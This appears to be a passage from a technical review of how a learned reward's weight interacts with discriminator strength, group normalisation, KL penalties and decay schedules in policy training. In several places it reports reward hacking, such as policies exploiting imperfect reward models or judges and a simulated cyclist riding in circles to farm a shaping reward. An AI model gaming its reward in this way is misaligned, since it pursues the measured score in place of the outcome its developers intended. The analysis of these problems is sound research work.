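This is the most direct measurement of how a policy's scores change as its discriminator gets stronger, and the scores fell. The experiment is somewhat artificial, because in ordinary co-training the policy keeps changing and the discriminator has less time to catch up. The practical damage also seems limited. Diwan and colleagues found that normal adversarial training imitated the clips about as well as their own method, which uses a fixed reward. They say it is an open question why adversarial methods work so well despite the problem, and suggest that the changing inputs may keep the discriminator from becoming perfect.

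How flat the reward becomes depends on the formula. Suppose one motion has D = 0.01 and a worse one has D = 0.001. Their rewards differ by only about 0.009 if the reward is D or −log(1 − D). With log D or the logit, they differ by about 2.3, so the reward still clearly favors the better motion. If D rounds to exactly zero, log D is minus infinity, and Diwan and colleagues warn that the policy updates become arbitrary.

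Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about flat rewards in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. The reward variance for a prompt is the variance of the scores of outputs drawn from the policy, and a reward model's accuracy is the share of output pairs that it ranks correctly. The two are independent, because a model can rank every pair correctly while giving all the likely outputs almost the same score.

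Let V be the average reward variance at the start of training. Policy gradient needs time at least proportional to V^(−1/3) to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, however accurate the reward model is. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small and also keeps it from growing quickly. The theorem assumes exact gradients, very small steps and a reward model that does not change.

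The researchers tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They treated one high-quality reward model as the true reward and trained five imperfect ones to approximate it. They also made a version of the true reward with the same rankings but scores closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

The squeezed reward had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. The imperfect model with the highest variance, 0.630, ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. Over six epochs, the policy's true reward rose significantly more slowly with the squeezed reward than with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect models worked better than the true reward, whose variance was 0.256. With longer training, the imperfect rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward could decline as the policy began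 to exploit them.

Across the seven rewards, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.28. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because seven rewards is a small sample and Razin and colleagues deliberately made one of them accurate but flat. They note that more accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking.

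If a discriminator is strong enough to score every policy output near zero, its reward has almost no variance. Decaying the weight λ would not help, because it would weaken what is left of the signal. Multiplying rewards by a constant c multiplies their variance by c², so halving λ cuts the variance of the weighted reward to a quarter.

### Noise from an undertrained discriminator

A near-perfect discriminator may give too little information, but an undertrained one often gives wrong scores. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in tasks where the policy gathers information for a classifier, which the paper calls a discriminator. In one task, the policy moves a 4-by-4-pixel window around a cluttered image to find a handwritten digit, and the discriminator guesses the digit from what the window has revealed. The reward increases with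 the probability that the discriminator gives the correct digit.

One experiment compared normal co-training with a run whose rewards came from a classifier that had already finished training. The finished classifier made the policy learn faster and reach higher accuracy. The paper calls this swap "reward hacking", which is confusing because no policy is exploiting a flaw.

This classifier identifies digits rather than separating real examples from generated ones, so it resembles the malicious-code classifier more closely than an ordinary discriminator does. Starting with a fully trained classifier helped, whereas it should have made matters worse if strong classifiers destabilised policies. This result is another reason to doubt a schedule that gives the classifier its largest weight at the start.

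The finished classifier was also frozen, which removed non-stationarity, so the swap does not completely isolate the effect of noise. However, Li and colleagues found that a reward formula less sensitive to errors closed much of the gap while the classifier was still changing, which suggests that noise was a large part of the problem.

They also explain why logarithmic rewards are more affected by noise. If the classifier's estimate is off by 0.05, the logarithm changes by less than 0.06 when the correct probability is 0.9, but by about 0.4 or 0.7, depending on the direction of the error, when it is 0.1. To a first approximation, the variance of the error in the reward is proportional to 1/p², where p is the correct probability. A logarithm helps against flatness by preserving differences between low-scoring outputs, but it also magnifies the errors in those scores.

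Li and colleagues compared the probabilities from the classifier in training with those from the finished one to see whether the errors had a consistent direction. The average difference was close to zero except at the very beginning. Because a logarithm falls more steeply than it rises, errors in p that average zero still make log p, and therefore a logarithmic reward, slightly too low on average.

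Adversarial imitation shows a similar weakness early in training. Orsini and colleagues first trained policies to copy the expert's actions, but the policies' performance usually dropped quickly once adversarial training began. The researchers attribute this drop to updates based on a randomly initialised discriminator and value function.

To examine how the noise changes over time, Diwan and colleagues stopped training the walking policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples and continued to train only the discriminator. Rewards varied a lot between attempts by the same frozen policy, but less when the policy had trained for longer. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between attempts, but the trend is the opposite of the increase in noise that the decay schedule assumes.

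### A reward that keeps changing

Even an accurate discriminator can cause problems because its scores change as the policy changes. Under the formula for D*, an output's correct score depends on how often the policy currently produces it.

Diwan and colleagues illustrated this with a simple maze in which an agent learned to follow a demonstrated path. They plotted the reward for every move from one fixed position at several points in training. The discriminator's rewards for these moves kept changing as it lowered the reward for whatever the policy was doing at the time. The researchers' own reward, which they had trained beforehand on the demonstrations alone, stayed the same.

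*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) argues that forgetting makes the problem worse. Each round trains the discriminator to detect the latest policy, and a neural network may abruptly lose its ability to do an old task when it learns a new one. By the end of training, the discriminator may no longer detect the poor behaviour of the first policies. Its scores are then reliable only for policies close to the current one. If an update moves the policy further away, the discriminator may reward behaviour that it would have scored low earlier in training.

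A changing reward is a particular problem for PPO, whose value function is trained to predict the reward. Suppose the policy's outputs have been earning 0.4 on average, and a discriminator update lowers the average to 0.2. Until the value function adjusts, a typical output earns 0.2 less than predicted, and PPO makes it less probable even though the output is no worse than before. GRPO avoids this error as long as the same version of the discriminator scores every answer in a group.

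Orsini and colleagues found that the best learning rate for the discriminator could be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, which may be a sign that slower change helps. But a slow discriminator also takes longer to become near-perfect, so the result does not show whether the benefit comes from a steadier reward or a less flat one.

Diwan and colleagues also saw the effects of a changing reward in their own method, which switches between a series of pretrained reward functions as the policy improves. The policy's return often dropped at a switch. When they added a fixed task reward, training became less unpredictable in its later stages. They suggest that a fixed component makes the total reward change less. Lowering λ would have a similar effect, because it scales down every change in the learned reward. This is a better argument for the decay than inflation is, but it calls for a small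 weight whenever the discriminator is changing quickly, which may be early in training rather than late.

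## What shrinking the weight does to the updates and the final policy

Lowering λ shrinks the learned reward but does not always reduce its effect on the policy. With a KL penalty, a smaller λ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Group normalisation, however, can cancel λ, in which case the schedule has no effect.

### With a KL penalty

Suppose a policy trains only on a learned reward and a KL penalty, and the training code does not normalise the rewards. For each prompt, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

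Σ π(y) · [ λ · r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π0(y) ) ]

The sum runs over all outputs, and π0 is the reference model. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot raise the total. The expression in square brackets must therefore have the same value for every output, and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp( λ · r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Su, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DGRO*, start from the same formula, without the λ, to build a method for training reasoning models.

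The formula depends on λ and β only through their ratio, so dividing λ by ten has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by ten. If the reference model assigns equal probability to two outputs, the reward gap between them is 1, and β = 0.5, then the better output gets 88% of the probability at λ = 1, 73% at λ = 0.5 and 55% at λ = 0.1. The printed formula in *Learning from Few Samples* reduces λ by 10%, which would lower the better output's probability from 88% to 86%.

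The equivalence no longer holds when there is also a verifiable reward, because a larger β weakens the effect of both rewards, while a smaller λ weakens only that of the learned one. Suppose one program passes its tests but gets a discriminator score of 0.1, and another fails but gets 0.9. With β = 0.5 and λ = 1, the passing program gets 60% of the probability. Reducing λ to 0.1 raises its share to 86%. Raising β to 5 instead lowers it to 51%, since the policy then stays close to the reference model.

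Co-training changes the formula, because the reward then depends on the policy. If the discriminator is always optimal and the reward is its logit, the average reward is −KL(π ‖ ρ), where ρ is the distribution of the reference examples. The policy that maximises the whole objective is then proportional to

ρ(y)^(λ/(λ+β)) · π0(y)^(β/(λ+β))

This is a compromise between the reference examples and the starting model. If one of two outputs makes up 80% of the reference examples and 50% of the starting model's outputs, the final policy produces it 72% of the time at λ = 1 and 56% at λ = 0.1, again with β = 0.5. Without a KL penalty, the policy produces it 80% of the time at every positive λ, so the weight affects only how quickly the policy matches the reference examples.

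### With group normalisation

If the learned reward is the only reward in GRPO, multiplying it by λ scales the group's standard deviation and the differences from its mean equally, so λ cancels:

A_i = (λ r_i − λ · mean) / (λ · standard deviation) = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

Four answers with discriminator scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 get advantages of 1.13, −1.13, 0.85 and −0.85, whether λ is 1 or 0.001. Implementations usually add a constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so λ doesn't cancel exactly. But if ε is one millionth, λ would have to fall to about three millionths before these advantages halved.

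Because GRPO applies the KL penalty after this step, lowering λ does not strengthen the penalty relative to the learned reward, but raising β still does. If there is only one reward, its weight also largely cancels when an algorithm normalises advantages over a whole batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, describes this normalisation as a common practical trick that many PPO implementations use.

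Normalisation cancels uniform inflation of the scores just as it cancels the weight. If an improving discriminator doubled every score in a group, or added 0.3 to each, the advantages would stay the same. The decay schedule would therefore not be needed to correct this inflation, and could not correct it.

### With a verifiable reward as well

When the code adds a verifiable reward before normalising, λ does have an effect. Suppose the first two of the four answers pass their tests and the other two fail. Their advantages are:

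| λ | Passes, score 0.9 | Passes, score 0.1 | Fails, score 0.8 | Fails, score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.16 | −0.33 | −1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.57 | −0.66 | −1.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.92 | −0.94 | −1.06 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

At λ = 1, the passing answer that the discriminator scores low is barely reinforced. Reducing λ to 0.1 makes reinforcement depend almost entirely on the test results, which is presumably what the engineers intended.

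Even in this example, decay slightly strengthens the test reward as well as weakening the discriminator. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that the variance of a summed reward is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. The two rewards here are uncorrelated, so the variance is 0.25 + 0.125λ². Cutting λ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the standard deviation from 0.61 to 0.50. Dividing by this smaller standard deviation makes a passed test worth 22% more, and the discriminator's influence falls by a factor of 8 instead of 10.

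If all four answers pass, the verifiable reward gives no useful advantage, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes. Only the discriminator's scores still differ, so they alone determine the advantages, which are again 1.13, −1.13, 0.85 and −0.85 for any positive λ, however small.

*ViRA* (2026), a paper on training models to inspect high-resolution images, gives an extreme example. Suppose all 12 answers in a group earn the same reward, except that one also receives a small penalty for an extra zoom. That answer gets an advantage of −3.32, however small the penalty. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1.

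Groups like these become more common as the policy improves. If each answer passes with probability 0.5, all four answers in a group of four pass about 6% of the time. At a probability of 0.9, they all pass 66% of the time. Larger groups delay this but don't prevent it. In a group of 64, all the answers pass only 0.1% of the time at a pass rate of 0.9, but 53% of the time at 0.99. *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured the policy's accuracy on individual mathematics questions during GRPO training and found that it was near 0% or 100% on many of them.

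An exponential schedule never reaches zero, so in a GRPO recipe the discriminator would determine the advantages in a growing share of the groups until training ends, even though the schedule is meant to reduce its influence. Setting λ to exactly zero would remove this influence abruptly, because the advantages in an all-pass group are the same at λ = 0.0001 as at λ = 1. The harm is limited to flaws the tests miss, because if the discriminator's scores lead the policy to write programs that fail, the groups become mixed and the tests affect the advantages again.

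The same thing happens at the start of training in groups where every answer fails, and *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides direct evidence of the damage. Wang trained language models to complete household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points and failure none. The models also earned a reward, with a weight of 0.1, for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. A rule scored the predictions, so this was not a learned reward, but the algebra is the same.

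Over an episode, the prediction reward could add or subtract at most 0.1, but after normalisation it produced advantages with magnitudes of 7 to 9. The code pooled up to 200 individual steps into one group, which allows much larger values than a group of four. The models learned to predict their observations almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs finished with success rates of 1% or less. A run with a gradually falling weight also collapsed. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of runs without the prediction reward.

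Wang also notes that λ cancels only if the weighted reward's spread within the group is much larger than ε and the spread of any other reward term. The code also deducted a small penalty for invalid actions. At a low enough λ, this penalty would have dominated, and the prediction reward would have lost its influence even though the advantages stayed just as large.

### Normalisation that keeps the weight effective

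Several variants of GRPO preserve the effect of λ in an all-pass group. The simplest subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. CorrGRPO divides by a quantity that depends on the correlation between the rewards but not on their scales. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies the resulting advantages by that reward's weight, and normalises their sum over the whole batch.

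For the four passing answers above, the methods give the answer with a score of 0.9 the following advantages:

| Method | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| GDPO, before normalising over the batch | 1.13 | 0.11 |

The last step of GDPO can undo some of this. If half the groups in the batch are all-pass and half are like the mixed group above, the 0.11 rises to about 0.16, which is still small. If every group is all-pass, the value returns to 1.13 and λ cancels again.

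GDPO also keeps the weight's effect from depending on the scale of the discriminator's scores. If an improving discriminator spread its scores twice as widely, plain GRPO on the summed rewards would behave as if λ had doubled, and halving λ would compensate exactly. GDPO's normalization cancels the wider spread, so λ doesn't need to change.

However, the same step also amplifies very small differences between rewards. If a near-perfect discriminator gives four outputs scores between 0.010 and 0.013, GDPO produces advantages as large as it would for scores between 0.1 and 0.9. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this problem for group normalisation in general. When the differences within a group are no larger than the noise in the rewards, the advantages are still ordinary in size, but chance determines which answers get positive advantages.

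That paper also analyses normalising by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which makes each group's influence proportional to its reward variance. At λ = 0.1, the all-pass group above would have about 0.5% of the mixed group's influence, instead of equal influence.

Experiments have given conflicting results about which variant is best. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, against 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Without the division by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3%, but the model never learned the format. Removing that division had rescued Wang's agents. The division amplifies small rewards, which can be necessary when the reward is useful but is dangerous when it is exploitable.

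Lowering a reward's weight may have little effect even when normalisation doesn't cancel the change. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. In separate runs, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. The researchers attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. Cancellation in saturated groups may have contributed under GRPO, but GDPO was about as insensitive to the weight, so cancellation is unlikely to be the main cause. The experiment used fixed weights and rule-based rewards, but the result suggests that a 10% decay could easily make no measurable difference.

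### With a supervised loss

As λ falls in a recipe like that of *Learning from Few Samples*, training turns back into ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers.

A two-output example shows how far the optimum moves. Suppose output a makes up 20% of the reference answers and earns a learned reward of 1, while output b makes up 80% and earns 0. If q is the probability of a, training maximises

0.2 · log q + 0.8 · log(1 − q) + λ · q

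The solution is q = 45% at λ = 1, 22% at λ = 0.1, 20.8% at the paper's starting weight of 0.05, and 20.7% at its final weight of 0.045. A logarithmic reward can produce a gap larger than 1, so the real effect may be bigger, but the supervised loss dominates throughout.

In the policy gradient, the learned reward multiplies the term for the policy's own answer, while the term for the reference answer always has a weight of 1. If the classifier gives an answer a 0.1 probability of being malicious, the weighted reward for that answer shrinks over the run from −0.12 to −0.10 under the printed formula, or to −0.014 under the per-epoch version.

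Fine-tuning would probably make late training steadier by itself, because the reference answers stay the same while the policy's own answers and their scores vary from sample to sample. When λ falls to an eighth of its value, the variance that the learned reward contributes to the update also falls to a sixty-fourth. Training would become steadier even if the discriminator had never improved or its scores were random, so a smoother curve after decay is not evidence that high scores were the problem.

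An extra supervised loss can help even when its content is meaningless. Wang moved the prediction task out of the reward and trained the policy on the correct predictions with a cross-entropy loss. In one set of runs, the policy succeeded on 68.6% of tasks when trained on the correct predictions, and on an average of 78.8% when shuffled or random text replaced them. A control with the same amount of computation but no text to learn reached 48.6%. Wang concludes that the additional update acts as a regulariser, usefully restraining the policy. However, with an 8-billion-parameter model, training on the correct predictions at full weight led to collapse in two of three runs.

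These results concern agents in a simulated house, but they strengthen the suspicion that the cross-entropy loss accounts for much of the final policy's performance in *Learning from Few Samples*. Testing the effect of the decay would require several runs that keep this loss but hold λ constant, each at a different value.

### Lowering the learning rate

The learning rate is the size of the step that the policy's parameters take in response to each gradient. Engineers often reduce it during training too, and this also makes late training calmer. (The term "weight decay" normally means something else again, a technique that shrinks the parameters themselves.)

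If the learned reward is the whole objective and training uses plain gradient steps without normalisation, halving λ is the same as halving the learning rate, because both halve every update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that very large advantages make updates too aggressive, while tiny ones make them vanish. Either change would help with overly aggressive updates.

In any other recipe, lowering λ has a different effect from lowering the learning rate. Lowering λ changes the balance between the parts of the objective and so moves the optimum, whereas a lower learning rate slows all the parts together and leaves the optimum where it was. Under group normalisation with one reward, lowering λ has no effect, though a lower learning rate still slows the updates.

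The same is nearly true with Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training uses. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. If all the gradients slowly shrink by half, so does this measure, and the steps stay about the same size.

Su and colleagues provide some evidence that the scale of a reward acts like a learning rate when it isn't normalised. Their method subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. They trained a model on logic puzzles with rewards ranging from −1 to 1, −3 to 3 or −5 to 5, and ran each setting three times. Accuracy generally rose faster with the wider ranges. But they kept the penalty for moving away from the previous policy constant, so a wider range also made that penalty relatively weaker, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

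A run with constant λ and a falling learning rate would be a natural control for any decay schedule. If it were as stable as the run with decaying λ, the instability would come from the size of the updates in general, not from the discriminator.

### When the schedule affects the final policy

If the objective has a single optimum and training continues under the last value of λ until it converges, the earlier values do not affect the final policy. A schedule that falls from 1 to 0.1 then ends with the same policy as a constant weight of 0.1. The objective with a KL penalty has a single optimum, at least when the policy can be any probability distribution.

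Real training runs stop earlier. A simplified model of training shows how much difference this makes. Take two outputs with a reward gap of g. Let z be the logarithm of the odds of producing the better one, measured relative to the reference model. In an idealised form of policy training with step size η, each update changes z to

z + η · (λ · g − β · z)

Suppose two runs used different values of the weight λ in the past but use the same values from now on. Each update multiplies the difference between the runs by 1 − ηβ. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.5, less than 1% of the difference remains after 1,000 updates. With the same η and β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, 67% remains.

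Without a KL penalty, the difference never shrinks. The final policy then depends on the sum of the weights over the run, not their order. A weight that declines exponentially by 10% over the run has the same total as a constant weight set 5% below the starting value. The best comparison for a schedule is therefore a constant weight with the same average, or one equal to the schedule's last value if the recipe converges. Comparing the schedule only with a constant weight equal to its starting value cannot show whether the decline itself matters.

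The schedule can also matter at convergence if several policies are equally good. Once λ reaches zero, a reward for passing tests is the same for a readable program and an unreadable one that both pass. Whichever kind the discriminator encouraged earlier may well persist, which could be a good reason to use a learned reward early and then withdraw it. An ordinary neural network can also settle in a local optimum, where no small change improves the objective although a distant policy would do better. The early values of λ may determine which local optimum it reaches.

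Lost diversity makes early effects even harder to reverse, because policy gradient training uses only outputs that the policy produces. If early training reduces the probability of a useful approach to one in a million, there is only about a 6% chance that it will appear in 1,000 groups of 64 answers. Restoring the right reward does not help if the policy never produces the outputs it would reinforce. In theory, a KL penalty pulls the probability back up, but in practice the code usually estimates that penalty from the policy's own outputs too.

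Wang observed this kind of irreversibility. After an agent had collapsed into predicting its observations and doing nothing useful, none of the remedies Wang tried, including changing the weight, restored it. The only schedule that avoided the collapse withdrew the prediction reward early, while the agent's performance was still improving. By the time a gradual decay had made the weight small, the policy could no longer recover.

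*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) shows the opposite case, where decay does erase an early influence. The method keeps two separate tables that estimate the long-term value of each action, one under the true reward and the other under an adviser's reward. The agent chooses actions by the first table plus a weighted contribution from the second, and the weight falls linearly to zero.

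In a two-by-two grid, an adviser rewarded the agent for moving away from its goal. The agent still learned the shortest route once the bad advice had faded. Good advice made learning faster in a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. The researchers averaged results over 30 to 50 runs, but they tuned the length of the decay to the quality of the advice, using 5 episodes for bad advice in the small grid and 50 for good. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises this reliance on tuning because a fixed schedule may waste samples on bad advice or withdraw good advice too soon.

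The method works largely because the advice never affects the estimates for the true reward, and because the agent can easily revisit every square of the grid. Neither is true of a language model, since the learned reward changes the same parameters as every other part of the objective, and the model cannot try every possible text.

### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to add guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999, following an experiment by other researchers who had rewarded a simulated cyclist for making progress toward a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles and collect the reward again and again. Potential-based shaping prevents this by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adding the following reward for a move from s to s′:

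F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a reward, and moving back brings a penalty of about the same size, so riding in circles gains nothing.

Summing the shaping rewards over an episode cancels every potential except the first and last, because each of the others is added once and subtracted once. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the potential of every final state is set to zero by convention. The total is then −Φ of the starting state, whatever the policy does.

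Suppose γ = 1 and a discriminator's score for an unfinished program serves as its potential. Two programs start from the same prompt, which has a potential of 0.5. Halfway through, one has a potential of 0.7 and the other 0.2, and both end at a potential of zero. The first receives shaping rewards of +0.2 and then −0.7, while the second receives −0.3 and then −0.2, so both total −0.5. The policy learns earlier which program looks promising, but the shaping reward gives neither finished program an advantage over the other.

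An ordinary discriminator score lacks this guarantee because it gives finished programs different rewards to change which ones the policy prefers, which potential-based shaping rules out. Rewriting the score as a difference of potentials would restore the guarantee by removing the score's effect on the optimum. Potential-based shaping therefore suits engineers who want the learned reward to speed up training on some other task, but it cannot make the policy resemble the reference examples more closely than that task requires.

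Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that change over time, as a co-trained model's scores do. The reward must use the potential that applied on leaving s and the one that applies on arriving at s′. Bahrpeyma shows that the same rule governs a changing weight w, which has to go inside the difference:

F = γ · w_new · Φ(s′) − w_old · Φ(s)

Multiplying the whole difference by the old weight stops the potentials from canceling. If the weight falls from 1 to 0.9 during a move to a state with a potential of 0.7, the agent receives an extra 0.07 just for arriving there. Changing the weight only between episodes avoids this problem, because each episode then uses a single weight and its potentials still cancel.

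A co-trained discriminator causes further problems even when used as a potential. Its scores depend on the policy's past behaviour, and Bahrpeyma cautions that the guarantee for the original task does not automatically extend to potentials that depend on the learner. *A Variance Minimization Approach to Temporal-Difference Learning* (2024) adds that if the potential never settles, the agent's value estimates may not settle either.

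In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning arbitrary advice into a changing potential learned during training. They believed that starting the potential at zero would preserve the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof and showed that, with bad advice, the method did not converge to the shortest route in a two-by-two grid. Their correction restored the guarantee, but with it even good advice slowed learning.

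Group normalisation also causes problems. Wang's prediction reward was a difference, but GRPO normalised the individual steps before the differences had cancelled.

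## Experiments that change the weight during training

The fairest control for a weight schedule is usually a constant weight with the same sum over all updates. If the scheduled weight falls linearly from 1 to 0, that constant is 0.5.

Researchers have tried falling, rising and self-adjusting weights, but few of them included a constant weight with the same total.

### A falling bonus for guided answers

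In *Think Outside the Policy*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with ICPO, a method that builds on GRPO. (They are not the group that studied mathematics verifiers.) The policy writes eight answers to each problem, and a ninth after reading a worked solution to another problem. If this guided answer is correct, it replaces one of the eight at random, and the policy learns to give similar answers without the worked solution in its prompt.

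A rule gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. One version of ICPO also adds a bonus to the guided answer:

bonus = α · (1 − t/T)

Here t is the training step, T is the total number of steps (400), and α is 1, so a guided answer earns 2 at the start, 1.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. The decay is meant to let the policy imitate the guided answers early on without relying on them for too long.

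The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Starting model | GRPO | ICPO without the bonus | ICPO with the falling bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.4 | 52.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.0 | 51.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.4 | 53.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8 | 13.9 | 14.4 |

Most of ICPO's advantage over GRPO comes from the guided answers themselves. The bonus lowered the scores of three models and raised the scores of two, never by more than 1.5 points. The results were just as mixed when a model got 32 attempts at each problem and needed only one correct answer. With the bonus, the score of Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 74.6 to 70.5, while that of Qwen3-8B rose from 80.9 to 82.0.

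The bonus looks better on three tests outside mathematics. It raised the average score from 57.1 to 59.7 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 74.3 to 75.3 for Qwen3-8B and from 51.6 to 52.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. However, the largest gain, for Qwen3-1.7B, comes entirely from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, where the model's score rose from 27.8 to 36.4. Random guessing scores about 25. The bonus slightly lowered the model's scores on the other two tests.

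The researchers do not report repeated training runs, so chance could explain differences of a point or two. They also did not train a version with a constant bonus, so their comparison shows the effect of adding a declining bonus but not how much of that effect comes from the decline. A constant bonus of 0.5 would have given the same total exposure. Because a rule awards the bonus, the experiment provides little evidence about a discriminator whose scores change during training.

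Some evidence suggests that the bonus had a lasting effect. On problems from the dataset that supplied the worked solutions, the policy trained with the bonus had moved further toward that dataset's style than the policy trained without it, even though the bonus had fallen to zero by then. ICPO's settings set the strength of the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective removes an early influence.

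Group normalisation also interferes with the decline, although the bonus still fades as intended when the guided answer and three of the other seven are correct. In that case, the guided answer's advantage falls from 1.98 at the start of training to 1.61 halfway through and 1 at the end, while the advantage of each other correct answer rises from 0.54 to 0.75 and then to 1.

If all eight answers are correct, however, the guided answer gets 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, whatever the size of the bonus. This continues until the bonus reaches zero at the last step. In these groups, training makes seven correct answers less likely because they lack the bonus, even though the bonus is being phased out. The researchers did not measure how often this happened.

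### A falling weight on a judge

The film-trailer experiment by Zhao and colleagues included both a constant weight of 0.5 on a judge's scores and a schedule that lowered the weight from 0.5 to zero partway through training. The schedule's total exposure is 12.5, compared with 25 for the constant weight.

A constant weight of 0.25 would match the schedule's total weight over training. Zhao and colleagues tested only constant weights of 0.5 and 0 (no judge), and the schedule beat both. A moderate constant weight might also have beaten both, if it kept some of the judge's useful guidance without making its flaws worth exploiting. Or it might only have delayed the reward hacking, in which case the schedule worked because it removed the judge's influence before the hacking began. The published runs don't show which would have happened.

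### Weights that keep a score at a target

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues made the weight depend on the score instead of lowering it at a set time. They studied rewards that combine several reward models, each covering a different aspect of quality. Higher scores from a reward model go with better human ratings only up to a point, and pushing the score past that point makes the ratings worse. Their method tries to bring each score to that point and keep it there.

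The technique is Lagrangian relaxation, a standard way to optimise one quantity while holding another at a required value. With a single reward model, the objective is

−KL(πθ ‖ π0) + μ · ( E[ r ] − τ )

where τ is the target score and μ is the multiplier, which serves as the reward weight. The policy changes to increase this expression. Meanwhile, the training program raises μ if the average score is below the target and lowers μ if it is above. With several reward models, each has its own target and multiplier.

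The engineers need to know the target. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, finds it by training policies to maximise the reward model without a KL penalty. It then plots the reward model's scores against those of a "gold" model, which stands in for the true judge of quality, to find where the two diverge. This requires extra training runs and a trustworthy judge. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for the targets during a single run.

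They found that where the turning points fall depends strongly on how the component reward models correlate with each other. This is a problem for any schedule that engineers set separately for each reward, because a safe score for one reward model may depend on the others' scores. They also report that keeping the scores within their useful range improved the policy's performance in evaluation.

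According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, the original experiments used several rule-based rewards. The later paper replaced them with a single reward model based on a language model, which is closer to the usual method of learning from human feedback. The reward model still was not trained alongside the policy.

To see what the method would do if a score became inflated, suppose the starting model gives two outputs equal probability, and the better one scores 1 and the worse one 0. With a target of 0.75, the multiplier settles at about 1.10 and the better output has a 75% probability.

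If the better output's score then rises to 1.2 without any change in its quality, the average score exceeds the target and the program lowers the weight. The weight settles at about 0.43, and the better output's share falls to 62.5%. Advocates of decay would want the weight to fall in response to inflation, but this is too far. A weight of 0.92 would have cancelled the inflation exactly and kept the share at 75%. The target suited only the old scale of scores, so with a co-trained reward, engineers would have to keep revising it.

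With a frozen reward model, the multiplier can settle at a constant value. In theory, the final policy is then the same as if the weight had been fixed at that value from the start. The method helps by finding a good weight, and changing the weight during training need not contribute anything itself.

### A penalty that grows with the score

In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the KL penalty instead of the reward weight. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. One reward measured whether the image showed the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Another measured whether the requested text was legible. Both gave scores between 0 and 1.

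The penalty in this method keeps the policy close to the original image model. Its strength for each image is

β̂ = r · β

where r is the image's own score. A poor image receives a weak penalty, so the policy can move away from the original model to improve it. A high-scoring image receives a strong penalty, which should make it harder for the policy to drift into flaws in the reward late in training. Because a stronger penalty has a similar effect to a smaller reward weight, the reward's relative influence falls as scores rise.

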